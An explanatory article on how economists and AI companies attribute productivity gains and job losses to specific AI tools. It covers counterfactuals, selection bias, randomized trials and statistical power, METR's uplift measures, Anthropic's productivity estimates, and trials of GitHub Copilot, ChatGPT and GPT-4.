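# How productivity gains and job losses are attributed to specific AI deployments

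## What it means to say an AI tool caused a change at work

When a company gives its staff an AI tool, such as a chatbot that drafts replies to customers or an assistant that writes computer code, output may rise and jobs may disappear over the following months. Some of that change would have happened anyway, and attribution means estimating how much the tool caused. Economists try to estimate this using randomized trials, comparisons between offices that got the tool early and late, payroll records, and surveys and logs of how workers spend their time. AI companies and government bodies also use randomized trials to estimate how much an AI system would help someone do serious harm.

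All of these methods depend on comparing what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people or firms, over the same weeks, without the tool. The difference between the two is the treatment effect. The term comes from medicine, where the treatment is usually a drug, and the effect can be negative, as when a tool slows people down. Researchers often call a gain in human output or ability "uplift", and the next section covers ways to measure it.

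### The treatment is a deployment

In a drug trial, the treatment is a pill of known composition. The workplace equivalent is a deployment, which is a specific AI tool made available to specific people in a given form over a given period. The form includes the version of the underlying model, the screen or program people use to reach it, the vendor's hidden instructions and safety filters, and the training staff get. A change in any of these can change the effect.

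AI tools can change in the middle of a study. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who run randomized controlled trials (RCTs) of AI tools or similar studies. One of them described a model that began refusing many more requests while keeping the same name, and the research team could no longer access the earlier version. The interviewee said that a three-month trial that runs across an update like that compares "apples and oranges". If the update reaches every user at once, the comparison between people with and without the tool can still be sound, but it measures the effect of a product that changed during the three months, not of one fixed model.

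Training and practice matter too. Another interviewee expected little gain from a complete novice and possibly much more from the same person after six months' practice. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that if only the group with the AI gets training, and that training teaches them something about the subject, the AI gets credit for the effect of the training. It suggests training both groups. An employer deciding whether the tool and training together are worth buying could reasonably count the training as part of the deployment, as long as the write-up makes that clear.

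"AI" in general cannot be a treatment in this sense, because it specifies neither the tool nor what the tool is compared with. The statistician Paul Holland argued in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986) that the effect of a cause is always relative to some other cause. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues gave the example of Copilot, a coding assistant. Programmers already had autocomplete, so Copilot's effect compared with autocomplete differs from its effect compared with a bare text editor, and a study can measure either correctly. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore treats any single trial as evidence about "a specific configuration" and not about AI in general.

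### Ten clerks, and the half of the table nobody sees

Suppose an insurance company employs ten clerks who write reports on claims, and in March it buys an AI tool that drafts the reports. The table gives invented figures for each clerk's reports per week in February, when nobody had the tool, and in two versions of March.

| Clerk | February, no tool | March without the tool | March with the tool | Effect of the tool |
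|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 17 | 20 | 22 | +2 |
| Ben | 15 | 18 | 20 | +2 |
| Carla | 13 | 17 | 18 | +1 |
| Dev | 13 | 16 | 15 | −1 |
| Ella | 12 | 15 | 17 | +2 |
| Femi | 9 | 12 | 15 | +3 |
| Grace | 8 | 11 | 14 | +3 |
| Hugo | 8 | 10 | 13 | +3 |
| Ines | 6 | 9 | 14 | +5 |
| Jon | 9 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Average | 11 | 14 | 16 | +2 |

The average treatment effect is two extra reports a week. That average includes Ines, who gains five, and Dev, who does worse with the tool than without it. Holland warned that when effects vary a lot from person to person, even a carefully estimated average may be irrelevant to the person you care about.

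No one can observe this whole table, because Ana works through March either with the tool or without it, and so does everyone else. Ten of the twenty March figures therefore never exist, and no one can fill in the last column, since each entry needs both numbers. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. The quality of an attribution method depends on where it finds substitutes for the ten missing figures.

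### Two tempting comparisons

The easiest way to estimate what would have happened without the tool is to look at what happened before it. The company gives all ten clerks the tool in March, sees them average 16 reports each, up from 11 in February, and announces a gain of five. The tool accounts for only two of those. The clerks would have written the other three anyway, perhaps because they had another month's practice or because head office had shortened the claim form. If March had been a slow month, the same method would have understated the gain or even shown a loss.

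A before-and-after comparison can sometimes show that one thing caused another. In Holland's example, a person who flicks a light switch and sees the room light up can fairly conclude that the switch did it, because the room would otherwise have stayed dark. Holland called the underlying assumption temporal stability, and it rarely holds in offices. The comparison is even less reliable when a company gives the tool to people who have just had their worst month, because people picked for an unusually bad result tend to return towards their normal level with or without help.

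The other obvious substitute is the colleagues who did not take up the tool. Say the company lets anyone sign up, and the five quickest clerks do, Ana through Ella. In March these volunteers average 18.4 reports and the other five average 10.8. The gap is 7.6, nearly four times the true average effect. With the full table in hand it is easy to see where the gap comes from. Without the tool the volunteers would have averaged 17.2, so the tool added 1.2 for them, and the remaining 6.4 was there already:

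observed gap (7.6) = effect on the volunteers (1.2) + selection bias (6.4)

Selection bias is the difference there would have been between the two groups if neither had had the tool. The company cannot calculate this, because the 17.2 is in the half of the table it cannot see. Even a perfect correction would give only the effect on people who volunteer, 1.2, whereas the slower clerks who did not volunteer would have gained 2.8 on average.

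Selection can also hide a benefit. *Potential Outcomes Causal Model*, a chapter of the textbook *Causal Inference: The Mixtape*, describes ten invented cancer patients and a perfect doctor who gives each one whichever of two treatments will lead to the longer life. Across all ten, surgery adds an average of 0.6 years compared with chemotherapy. But the patients who get surgery live 7 years on average and those who get chemotherapy live 7.4, so a simple comparison makes surgery look harmful. Workers and managers can't predict outcomes perfectly, but they do choose tools based on what they expect to gain, which is enough to bias the comparison.

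Some methods combine the two substitutes by comparing the volunteers' change since February with everyone else's. These methods depend on parallel trends, the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool.

### Random assignment

If the company instead draws five of the ten names from a hat and gives those clerks the tool, whether Ana gets it no longer depends on how fast she is. Each clerk lands in the tool group in exactly half of the 252 possible draws. Over all those draws, the tool group therefore averages 16, the same as the full "with" column, and the other group averages 14, the same as the full "without" column. The average gap is exactly two. Random assignment removes selection bias in this sense, on average over the possible draws, and the company doesn't need to know which clerks are quick.

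Any one draw can still give a misleading estimate by chance. If the names drawn from the hat are Ben, Carla, Femi, Grace and Jon, they average 15.8 reports a week against 14.0 for the others, and the company estimates a gain of 1.8. If the names are Dev, Femi, Hugo, Ines and Jon, which is just as likely, the tool appears to reduce output by 2.4 reports a week.

The clerks who do not get the tool are the control group, and their results are used to estimate what would have happened to the other clerks without it. This works only if the tool is the sole difference in how the two groups are treated in March. That is harder to ensure with AI than with pills, because there is no convincing placebo for a chatbot and everyone knows which group they are in. The threats listed in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* include control workers who get discouraged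 and work less hard, which inflates the apparent effect, and control workers who work harder to show that they can manage without AI, which shrinks it.

Interference, a different failure, occurs when one person's AI use changes the outcomes of people in the control group. Suppose Ben passes the tool's best templates to the five clerks without it, and each of them writes one more report a week. The control average rises from 14 to 15 and the estimated effect drops from 1.8 to 0.8, although the tool is now doing more good. Interference can also make the tool look better than it is. If clerks with the tool quickly finish the simple claims in a shared queue and leave the awkward ones, the control group slows down and the estimated effect rises.

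People in the control group may also use AI on their own. One expert told Paskov and colleagues to expect far more of this than in a drug trial, where people who aren't given the drug usually can't get it. Researchers can limit sharing between groups by randomizing whole offices, so that colleagues who talk to each other are in the same group. But this makes the results less precise. If the performance of clerks in the same office tends to rise and fall together, 500 clerks in ten offices provide something closer to ten independent observations than to 500.

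### How sure a trial can be

A confidence interval is the range of effect sizes that the data do not rule out at a stated level, usually 95%. For the draw that gave an estimate of 1.8, the usual formula gives an interval from about 4 fewer reports to about 7.5 more. So the trial is compatible with the tool substantially lowering output, having no effect, or raising output by half. If each group had 50 clerks whose output varied as much as that of these ten, the interval would extend only about 1.4 reports on either side of the estimate.

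*Principles and Guidelines* offers a template for reporting such results. A claim that doesn't fit the template usually goes beyond its evidence. Filled in for the insurer, the template would read, "Among ten claims clerks at one company, a month's access to this drafting tool caused an estimated change of +1.8 reports a week (95% confidence interval −4 to +7.5), compared with the office's usual software. Claims about other clerks, other tools or longer periods need more evidence."

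Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a real effect of a given size, meaning that the interval excludes zero. With 50 clerks in each group, the insurer would detect a true gain of two reports about four times in five. With five in each group, it would do so about one time in eight, so a trial that small shows very little if it finds no gain. Such a trial also usually needs a measured gap of around five reports for the interval to exclude zero, so if it does detect the gain, it will probably overstate it more than twofold.

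Real studies are often not much more likely to detect a true effect. *Principles and Guidelines* gives the example of a trial with 30 people per group and a true effect of 0.4 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread between workers, about three and a half reports among the clerks). It puts the trial's power, or chance of detecting the effect, below 20%. That figure is consistent with the strict threshold the guidelines recommend for new claims, a result that chance alone would produce less than once in 200 trials. At the usual threshold of one in 20, the power is about one in three. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. Split evenly into two groups, 110 people give slightly better than even odds of detecting an effect of that size at the usual threshold.

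### Faster workers, more output, lost jobs

People discussing AI's effect at work often confuse three questions: whether workers got faster, whether the firm produced more, and whether anyone lost work. The clerks' trial answers only the first.

If all ten clerks had the tool, they would write 160 reports a week instead of 140. Whether the insurer then settles more claims depends on the rest of the company. If the managers who sign off reports can read only 140 a week, the extra 20 won't lead to more settlements. The counterfactual for the effect on claims is the same company without the tool. Researchers can't estimate it by comparing clerks within one company, so they need data from other companies, or at least other branches.

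Measuring the effect on jobs requires a different comparison. Suppose only 140 claims a week come in. Nine clerks with the tool could handle them, so the company might dismiss someone, leave the next vacancy unfilled, let everyone go home earlier, or cut its prices and win more customers. The person who loses out could be Ella, who was in the control group and never used the tool, an applicant the company would otherwise have hired, or a clerk at a rival insurer. Comparing clerks with the tool to clerks without it would not show that the tool caused any of these losses. This interference is too widespread for any seating plan to fix. Causal Inference: The Mixtape makes the general point that a change can leave wages alone when a few people get it but move wages across a whole market when everyone does.

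In trials of dangerous capabilities, researchers ask the speed question about harmful tasks. They test, for example, whether people with an AI model get further with a step towards a biological weapon than people with only internet search. Seven of the 16 studies covered in Paskov and colleagues' interviews dealt in some way with this kind of misuse. Their results, like the insurer's, depend on who is in the control group and what they can use.

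## Three measures of productivity uplift

The insurer's clerks all wrote the same kind of report, so counting reports was a fair way to measure their work. Most jobs mix several tasks, and an AI tool speeds up some more than others. Workers respond by dividing their time differently among tasks, which economists call task substitution. An engineer who can write code in half the time may write twice as much, or build things that weren't worth the effort before. The measured gain then depends on which tasks the researcher times.

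*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), a note for the AI research nonprofit METR, separates three measures. "Old tasks" are what someone would do on a typical day before AI was available. "New tasks" are what they do once AI is an option, whether or not they use it for a particular task.

- Uplift on old tasks is the time the old tasks take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
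- Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the new tasks.
- Uplift in value is the worth of what the person gets done in a day with AI, divided by the worth of what they got done in a day of the same length without it.

A ratio of 1.33 means a gain of 33%.

### Four documents and four pull requests

A companion note from METR gives an example. A software engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code), each of which takes an hour. An AI tool then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of task, so now finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

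uplift on old tasks = (4 + 4 hours) ÷ (4 + 2 hours) = 8 ÷ 6 = +33%

uplift on new tasks = (4 + 8 hours) ÷ (4 + 4 hours) = 12 ÷ 8 = +50%

The uplift in value falls between the two, depending on how well extra pull requests substitute for documents the engineer could have written. As an illustration, METR sets a day's value at the square root of documents times pull requests, which is higher for a balanced mix. The day's value then rises from 4 to about 5.7, a gain of 41%.

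The three measures differ more when the speed-up is larger. Suppose a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one. Under the same value formula, the engineer still splits the day evenly, and goes from four documents and 0.8 of a pull request to four of each. The old day's work now takes 4.8 hours instead of eight, an uplift of 67%. The new day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, an uplift of 200%. Value rises by 124%. These figures all describe one person using one tool, but a company that published only the new-task figure of 200% would report that productivity had tripled, when by value it had slightly more than doubled.

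### Why old-task uplift is normally the smallest

In the milder case, AI lets the engineer finish the old day's work in six hours and spend the other two on more of the same mix, producing a third more of everything. If the engineer chooses a different mix, it should be because that mix is at least as good, so the old-task uplift is a floor on the overall improvement.

The same reasoning in reverse gives an upper limit on the gain. Without AI, the new day's work would have taken 12 hours, so the engineer could have done two-thirds of it in eight. Before AI, the engineer chose to produce four documents and four pull requests instead, so the old day must have been worth at least two-thirds as much as the new one, and the gain can't be more than 50%. In 1924, Konüs proved the equivalent result for the cost of living. When prices fall, the saving on the old shopping basket understates how much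 better off shoppers are, and the saving on the new basket overstates it.

Both halves of the argument assume that a third more of everything is worth a third more. They also assume that people know where AI helps and divide their time to get the most value, which is much easier to doubt. METR points out that people act on the speed-up they perceive, which may not be the real one. People may also spend time on a tool now to get better at it later, and it is hard to give workers an incentive to maximise their productivity.

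When people divide their time badly, the order of the three measures may not hold. Suppose the engineer's bonus depends on the number of pull requests, so he spends one hour on a document and seven on pull requests, and finishes 14 of them. Under METR's value formula, this day is worth 6% less than his workday before AI, yet the uplift on new tasks is 88%. Or suppose his manager wants to see AI used on documents, where it doesn't help, so he writes seven documents and two pull requests. Value is again down 6%, and the uplift on new tasks is 12.5%, below the 33% on old tasks.

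### Cadillac tasks

An earlier draft of *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) compared AI to a change that cuts the price of a Cadillac to that of a Toyota while other cars' prices stay the same. Someone who then buys a Cadillac hasn't saved the difference between its old and new prices, because they would never have paid the old price. METR uses "Cadillac task" for something a person does only because AI has made it quick, and which is worth much less than the time it would have taken without AI.

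*Formal Uplift* gives the example of one of its two authors, who began building personal apps with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once the Opus 4.5 model could produce a working app in a single attempt. Apps that would have taken him months now took minutes. But he had built almost no apps before, even after earlier tools had made it easier, which is evidence that they weren't worth much to him. For a task like this, there is no limit to how much the uplift on new tasks can overstate the gain in value.

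Cunningham gives the example of spending five minutes a day having ChatGPT write literature reviews that would have taken him eight hours. He then does 16 hours' work in an eight-hour day, so the uplift on new tasks is about 100%. If he wrote no reviews before, the uplift on old tasks is zero. The true gain lies between zero and 100%, which is too wide a range to be very useful. He suspects it is well below 100%, because the time mostly goes on things he would otherwise have skipped.

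There is some evidence that such work is common. In a survey by Anthropic (2025), 132 of its engineers and researchers estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it, including interactive data dashboards, documentation, and exploratory work that wasn't worth doing by hand. They also reported spending slightly less time on each kind of task while producing considerably more, which is consistent with task substitution. The 27% figure is a guess by the staff of a company that sells the tool, and some of the extra work, such as additional testing, may be very valuable. But a calculation that credits AI with all the hours this work would have taken by hand counts hours that nobody would have spent.

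Cunningham and Whitfill conjecture that Cadillac tasks may partly explain why workers report feeling two to ten times more productive while GDP growth remains modest. Cunningham proposes testing this by adding an artificial delay to each use of AI, such as a few minutes of puzzles, and seeing which tasks people drop.

### The 17% estimate for Claude

In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory extrapolated from single tasks to the whole US economy. They sampled 100,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and had Claude estimate how long each task would take a competent professional without AI and how long it took the user with AI. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and Claude cut that by about 80%. Tamkin and McCrory then matched the conversations to O*NET,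 a US database of the tasks that make up each occupation, and weighted each task by its share of the nation's wages. By METR's account, people regularly used Claude for tasks making up around 11% of those wages.

gain ≈ share of work × ln(speed-up) = 0.11 × ln(5) ≈ 0.177

METR puts this at roughly 17%. Tamkin and McCrory assume that every firm will adopt AI within ten years. Spread over that period, the 17% comes to about 1.8 percentage points a year, which would double the recent rate of US productivity growth.

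The formula is an application of Hulten's theorem, by which a small improvement in one task raises total output in proportion to that task's share of costs. A fivefold improvement isn't small. For a change that large, the formula is only right if people keep spending the same share of their time on the task and so do five times as much of it, as METR's engineer did. If they behave differently, the answer moves a long way. Cunningham gives a more general version:

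output with AI ÷ output without = ((1 − s) + s × β^(ε−1))^(1/(ε−1))

Here s is the share of time the task took before AI, and β is the speed-up. The elasticity of substitution, ε, describes how readily people shift towards a task when it takes less time. His figures for a fivefold speed-up show how much the estimated uplift depends on ε and on whether the researcher measured the time share before or after AI arrived.

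| How readily people shift towards the faster task | Gain if it took 10% of time before AI | Gain if it takes 10% of time after AI |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (ε = 0) | 8.7% | 40% |
| A little (ε = 0.5) | 12.0% | 26.2% |
| Enough to keep its share of time constant (ε = 1) | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| A lot (ε = 2) | 40% | 8.7% |

The old-task uplift is 8.7% in every row of the middle column and the new-task uplift is 40% in every row of the last column, but the gain in value varies.

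Anthropic later ran a similar check in its fourth Economic Index report, which drew on a million conversations. The estimate of 1.8 points a year fell to between 0.7 and 0.9 with ε at 0.5 within each occupation, and rose to between 2.2 and 2.6 with ε at 1.5. With ε at 1, discounting each speed-up by how often Claude succeeded at the task lowered the estimate to 1.2 for chatbot conversations and 1.0 for businesses that connect to Claude through their own software. The choice of which tasks to count had a larger effect. The report counts only tasks that appear in at least 200 conversations. According to a footnote, Anthropic chose that cut-off because it reproduced the original 1.8, and counting every task with at least 15 conversations would have given roughly 5 points a year.

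METR thinks the 17% is probably too high, even though its weights come from the old mix of work and old-task uplift is normally too low. Each O*NET task covers many different kinds of work. One, for example, is "Prepare invoices, reports, memos, letters, financial statements, and other documents". The calculation takes the fivefold speed-up on the particular requests people sent to Claude and applies it to everything under that heading.

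Suppose a secretary spends eight hours a week on documents. Seven go on letters, which Claude can't help with because they depend on knowing the boss's mind, and one goes on turning source material into memos. With Claude, the secretary spends the same hours on each but produces five times as many memos. Claude's logs contain only the memos, so they show a fivefold speed-up for "documents". Tamkin and McCrory's method would apply that speed-up to all eight hours instead of one, making the gain eight times too large. If the secretary wrote almost no memos before using Claude, the true gain could be close to nothing.

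Anthropic lists a related limitation, that people probably bring Claude the tasks where they expect it to help most. Its method also misses the time users spend checking or fixing the work after they close the chat. Claude's time estimates are also rough. On 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times, they had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates, and they tended to be too high for short tasks and too low for long ones.

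The choice of tasks also affects other studies. METR (2026) used the same ratio in a study of coding-agent transcripts, which cover only work that people chose to do with AI. A trial can err in the other direction and understate uplift. In a trial by METR (2026), between 30% and 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, so the trial was missing tasks where the uplift was probably high.

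### What counts as output

Researchers can rarely observe value, so they measure proxies such as minutes per task, pull requests, lines of code, or a grader's mark. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants and found 187 different markers of productivity or closely related concepts. The median paper that set out to study productivity used five. Even "task completion time" was measured in seconds in some papers and as a percentage change or an agreement rating in others.

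Whether a study finds a productivity gain depends partly on the marker it uses. Of the results that Wittig and colleagues could classify in the papers explicitly about productivity, 63% were positive, 10% negative and the rest neutral or mixed. Results were positive for 71% of markers based on developers' perceptions, compared with 55% of objective markers. The positive share was 81% where a paper only described a tendency and 54% where it reported a statistical test. Some questionnaires make it hard to tell no change from a decline, since a developer who disagrees with "my productivity is improved using the AI tool" might mean either. The reviewers describe their comparisons as exploratory because one paper could contribute several results. They counted the directions of effects but could not pool their sizes.

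Time measures showed the most consistent gains. The main exceptions were the time until a pull request was reviewed and the time until it was merged into the main code, where results were mixed. When developers write code faster, more pull requests can end up waiting for review.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, recorded this at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer through AI. Pull requests per active developer went from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, though AI probably caused only part of the rise. Other markers over the same period look quite different:

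| Marker | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Monthly spending on Claude Code per developer | $42 (July 2025) | $856 |

The load on each reviewer also roughly doubled. The share of changes that engineers later had to undo stayed flat, which is somewhat reassuring. The share that got merged held fairly steady too, but it is a weak measure of quality once reviewers approve more changes without comment.

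A public target gives people a reason to game it, for example by splitting one change into three. He and colleagues checked for this and found that pull requests had become larger, that features and bug fixes had grown faster than routine maintenance, and that longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. These checks make it unlikely that gaming explains the doubling, but He and colleagues acknowledge that the checks don't measure what the added code accomplishes. Even without gaming, a count can rise much faster than value. In the first example, the pull requests of METR's engineer doubled while their value rose by 41%.

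Lines of code are an even worse measure, because a long program may do no more than a short one and costs more to maintain. One organisation in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) went from about four million lines of AI-generated code a year to a projected fifteen million a month, a 45-fold increase. An interviewee there could tell that the tool was doing something but had no way to put a monetary value on those lines.

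Companies also announce the share of their code that AI writes. That share doesn't measure how much a developer gets done in an hour, and it can rise because the company has changed what it counts. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, found that the evidence for Google's rising share was two statements its chief executive made eighteen months apart, neither with a published method.

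Graded quality comes closer to measuring value, and it can show when a tool makes people faster but careless. It needs graders who don't know which work involved AI and a rubric that rewards what the employer cares about. In the Wittig review, code quality covered 29 markers, from automated test coverage to how readable developers find the code. Three of its 16 classified results were negative, and two of the papers behind those three reported more bugs and issues.

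Satisfaction is easy to measure but can be a poor indicator of time saved. In *Beyond the Commit*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) asked developers at the bank BNY Mellon about GitHub Copilot. Of those who answered, 86% were satisfied or very satisfied, yet about 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. The correlation between the two answers was only 0.34. Nearly 400 developers were very satisfied but reported saving half an hour a week at most, while more than 100 who reported saving over two hours were neutral or unhappy.

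## Trials that give AI to some workers and not others

In the simplest kind of AI trial, individual workers are randomly assigned to get the tool or not. Since 2022, researchers have run such trials on freelancers, consultants, programmers and apprentices. Many brought people in for an hour or a day and gave everyone the same task. Others followed staff through months of ordinary work, where a firm can offer people a tool but often can't get them to use it.

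### The effect of access and the effect of use

Suppose the insurer now has 200 clerks and offers its drafting tool to a random 100 of them. Over the next month, the clerks offered the tool write an average of 108 reports each, and the others write 100. The 8% gain is the average effect on everyone offered the tool, including those who don't use it. This is called the effect of access, or the intention-to-treat effect.

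Now suppose 50 of the 100 clerks offered the tool use it, and 10 of the others get it anyway, perhaps through an account at home. The gap in take-up is 40 percentage points. Because the offers were assigned at random, about 10 clerks in the first group would also have used the tool without an offer. The offer made no difference to them or to the 50 who ignored it, so it changed only what the remaining 40 did. The first group wrote 800 more reports than the second. If those 40 clerks account for the whole difference, they wrote 20 more each on average.

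effect of use = effect of access ÷ gap in take-up = 8% ÷ 0.40 = 20%

Dividing by 0.40 assumes that the offer changes output only by getting people to use the tool. Suppose the invitation comes with a workshop on organising claims, and the workshop alone raises the group's average by two reports, including among clerks who never use the AI. Then the tool accounts for only six of the eight extra reports, and the true effect of use is 15%. The division turns a two-point error into a five-point error, and it widens the margin of error by the same factor. The calculation also assumes that nobody avoids the tool because the company offered it, and that clerks with the tool don't affect the output of clerks without it.

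The 20% applies to the 40 clerks whom the offer persuaded. It is weak evidence of AI's effect on the 10 enthusiasts or the 50 who weren't interested. It is also a percentage of the average clerk's output, which is 100 reports. If the 40 were slower clerks who would normally write 80, their 20 extra reports are a gain of 25%.

The effect of using an AI tool can differ a lot from the effect of being given access to it. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, by Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, reports a six-month trial of 6,000 workers in several industries, half of whom got an AI tool built into their email, document and meeting software. Those who used it spent three fewer hours a week on email, a cut of 25%. The average saving across everyone with access was 1.4 hours, which implies that the share of workers using the tool was a little under 50 percentage points higher in the group given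 access. A firm deciding whether to buy a licence for every employee should expect to save about 1.4 hours a week per employee, unless it can get more people to use the tool.

### Early trials on set tasks

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial run in May and June 2022, just before GitHub Copilot became generally available. The researchers recruited 95 programmers through the freelancing site Upwork and asked each to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. They gave 45 of them Copilot, which at the time suggested code as the programmer typed. The other 50 could use anything else, including internet search. A program counted as finished when it passed twelve automatic tests, and pay ranged from $20 to $160 depending on speed.

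The Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the control group took 161. The well-known "55.8% faster" figure means that the Copilot group took 55.8% less time. It worked about 2.3 times as fast as the control group, an uplift of 126%. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved runs from 21% to 89%, which corresponds to working about 1.3 to 9 times as fast.

These averages cover only people who finished. The paper doesn't make clear whether 35 programmers finished in total or 35 in each group, but either way the comparison leaves out at least a quarter of the 95. Random assignment makes the full groups alike on average, but the finishers in each group may still differ. If Copilot helped some weaker programmers finish a task they would otherwise have abandoned, their slow times raise the Copilot group's average, and the true time saving is larger. Other patterns of dropping out would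 make it smaller. Three of the paper's four authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which makes Copilot.

For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang ran an experiment in early 2023 with 453 college-educated professionals from the survey platform Prolific. Each did two 20- to 30-minute writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The other half signed up for Overleaf, a document editor of little use for the task, so that both groups had the same inconvenience. Professionals from the same occupations graded the work without knowing who had used AI.

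On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average and the ChatGPT group took 11 minutes, or 40%, less. Grades rose by 18%. These figures measure the effect of being given access to ChatGPT, whether or not people used it. In the treatment group 80% of people used it, as did 10% to 20% of the control group without being told to. Noy and Zhang estimate that group assignment determined use for 60% to 70% of people. Dividing the 11 minutes by that share, as above, gives a saving of about 16 to 18 minutes for those people.

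ChatGPT did most of the writing. A third of the treatment group reported submitting its first answer unedited, and those who did edit were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in a large block of text. Their editing didn't improve the grades, and ChatGPT's raw output scored as well as the work of people who used it. The gap between strong and weak writers narrowed because most people were submitting text that ChatGPT had written. Grades on the first task predicted grades on the second less well with ChatGPT (a correlation of 0.14) than in the control group (0.41).

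The tasks suited ChatGPT because they called for clear, generic prose and participants could paste the whole brief into the chatbot. They didn't need to know a particular customer or get obscure facts right. Noy and Zhang acknowledge this and expect direct gains in the real economy to be somewhat lower. When they asked again two weeks later, 34% of the treatment group had used ChatGPT at work in the past week, against 18% of the control group, and users rated it somewhat less useful than they had in the experiment.

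### A task on which AI made answers worse

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, using the April 2023 version of GPT-4. Each consultant worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short course on writing prompts. About half of them got an 18-step product development exercise, in which they invented a shoe for a neglected market and planned its launch. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 did this kind of work well. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more steps, worked about 25% faster, and got grades around 32% higher on average.

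The other half got a business case that the researchers had designed to make GPT-4 fail. A spreadsheet about a company's brands seemed to contain everything needed to choose the most promising one, but notes from interviews with company insiders pointed to a different one. GPT-4 tended to choose the wrong brand when someone simply pasted in the materials.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompt course |
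|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Graded coherence of the write-up (control group 5.9) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Consultants with AI were right 19 percentage points less often on average. The group with the prompt course did worst, although with about 120 people per group, the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance. The other two rows matter just as much for attribution, because a firm that measured only speed and how well the reports read would have recorded a productivity gain on a task where its consultants were giving more clients the wrong advice.

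The researchers chose one exercise because AI was good at it and another because AI was bad at it, so neither result is the average effect of GPT-4 on a consultant's work. Averaging the two wouldn't give that effect either, because the researchers picked the mix. Estimating it would require knowing how often consultants meet each kind of problem and whether they can tell which kind they are facing.

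Averages over people can also mislead. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), participants taught themselves a technical subject with either traditional resources or a chatbot. Access to the chatbot raised average performance, but the gains varied widely and depended on how skilled people were at using AI.

### Copilot at three companies

Three companies deciding whether to buy or extend GitHub Copilot ran the largest trials of a coding assistant in ordinary work. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed the data afterwards in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* and report that developers who used Copilot completed 26% more tasks a week, counting each pull request as a task. The estimate is much less certain than the sample of 4,867 developers suggests.

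In September 2022, Microsoft emailed a random half of 1,746 developers an invitation to sign up for Copilot. Two weeks later, only 8.5% of those invited had signed up. The company sent two reminders in February 2023, and take-up reached 42.5% within two weeks. By then ChatGPT had come out and developers in the control group were asking for Copilot too, and in April Microsoft gave them access. As a result, few developers in either group used Copilot for most of the roughly seven-month trial, and usage differed substantially between the groups for only a few weeks.

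At Accenture, a consulting firm that writes software for clients, 320 developers in Southeast Asia took part for five months in 2023. The treatment group got a training session as well as emails, and the company asked managers to encourage use. Take-up levelled off at just over 60%. The third company, an unnamed electronics manufacturer, gave Copilot to everyone over about six weeks and randomized only which teams got it first.

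The outcome was also noisy. Microsoft's developers had averaged 0.86 pull requests a week, with none in most weeks. Accenture's had averaged 0.13, or about one every eight weeks. With averages this low, one busy month by a few people can look like an effect of the tool.

| | Microsoft | Accenture | Electronics manufacturer | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers analysed | 1,521 | 316 | 3,030 | 4,867 |
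| Estimated gain in pull requests among users | 27% | 18% | 54% | 26% |
| 95% confidence interval | 2% to 53% | −19% to 55% | −30% to 138% | 6% to 46% |
| Weight in the combined estimate | 64% | 30% | 6% | |

The intervals and weights are calculated from the standard errors that Cui and colleagues published. They combined the three estimates by weighting each in proportion to one over its squared standard error, so noisier estimates count for less.

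combined gain ≈ (0.64 × 27%) + (0.30 × 18%) + (0.06 × 54%) ≈ 26%

The manufacturer accounted for 62% of the developers but only 6% of the weight in the combined estimate, because nearly all of its developers got the tool within weeks of each other, which left little time to compare those who had it with those who didn't. Only Microsoft's result is distinguishable from zero on its own. The interval of 6% to 46% describes these three companies combined and does not allow for how much the effect might differ at a fourth company.

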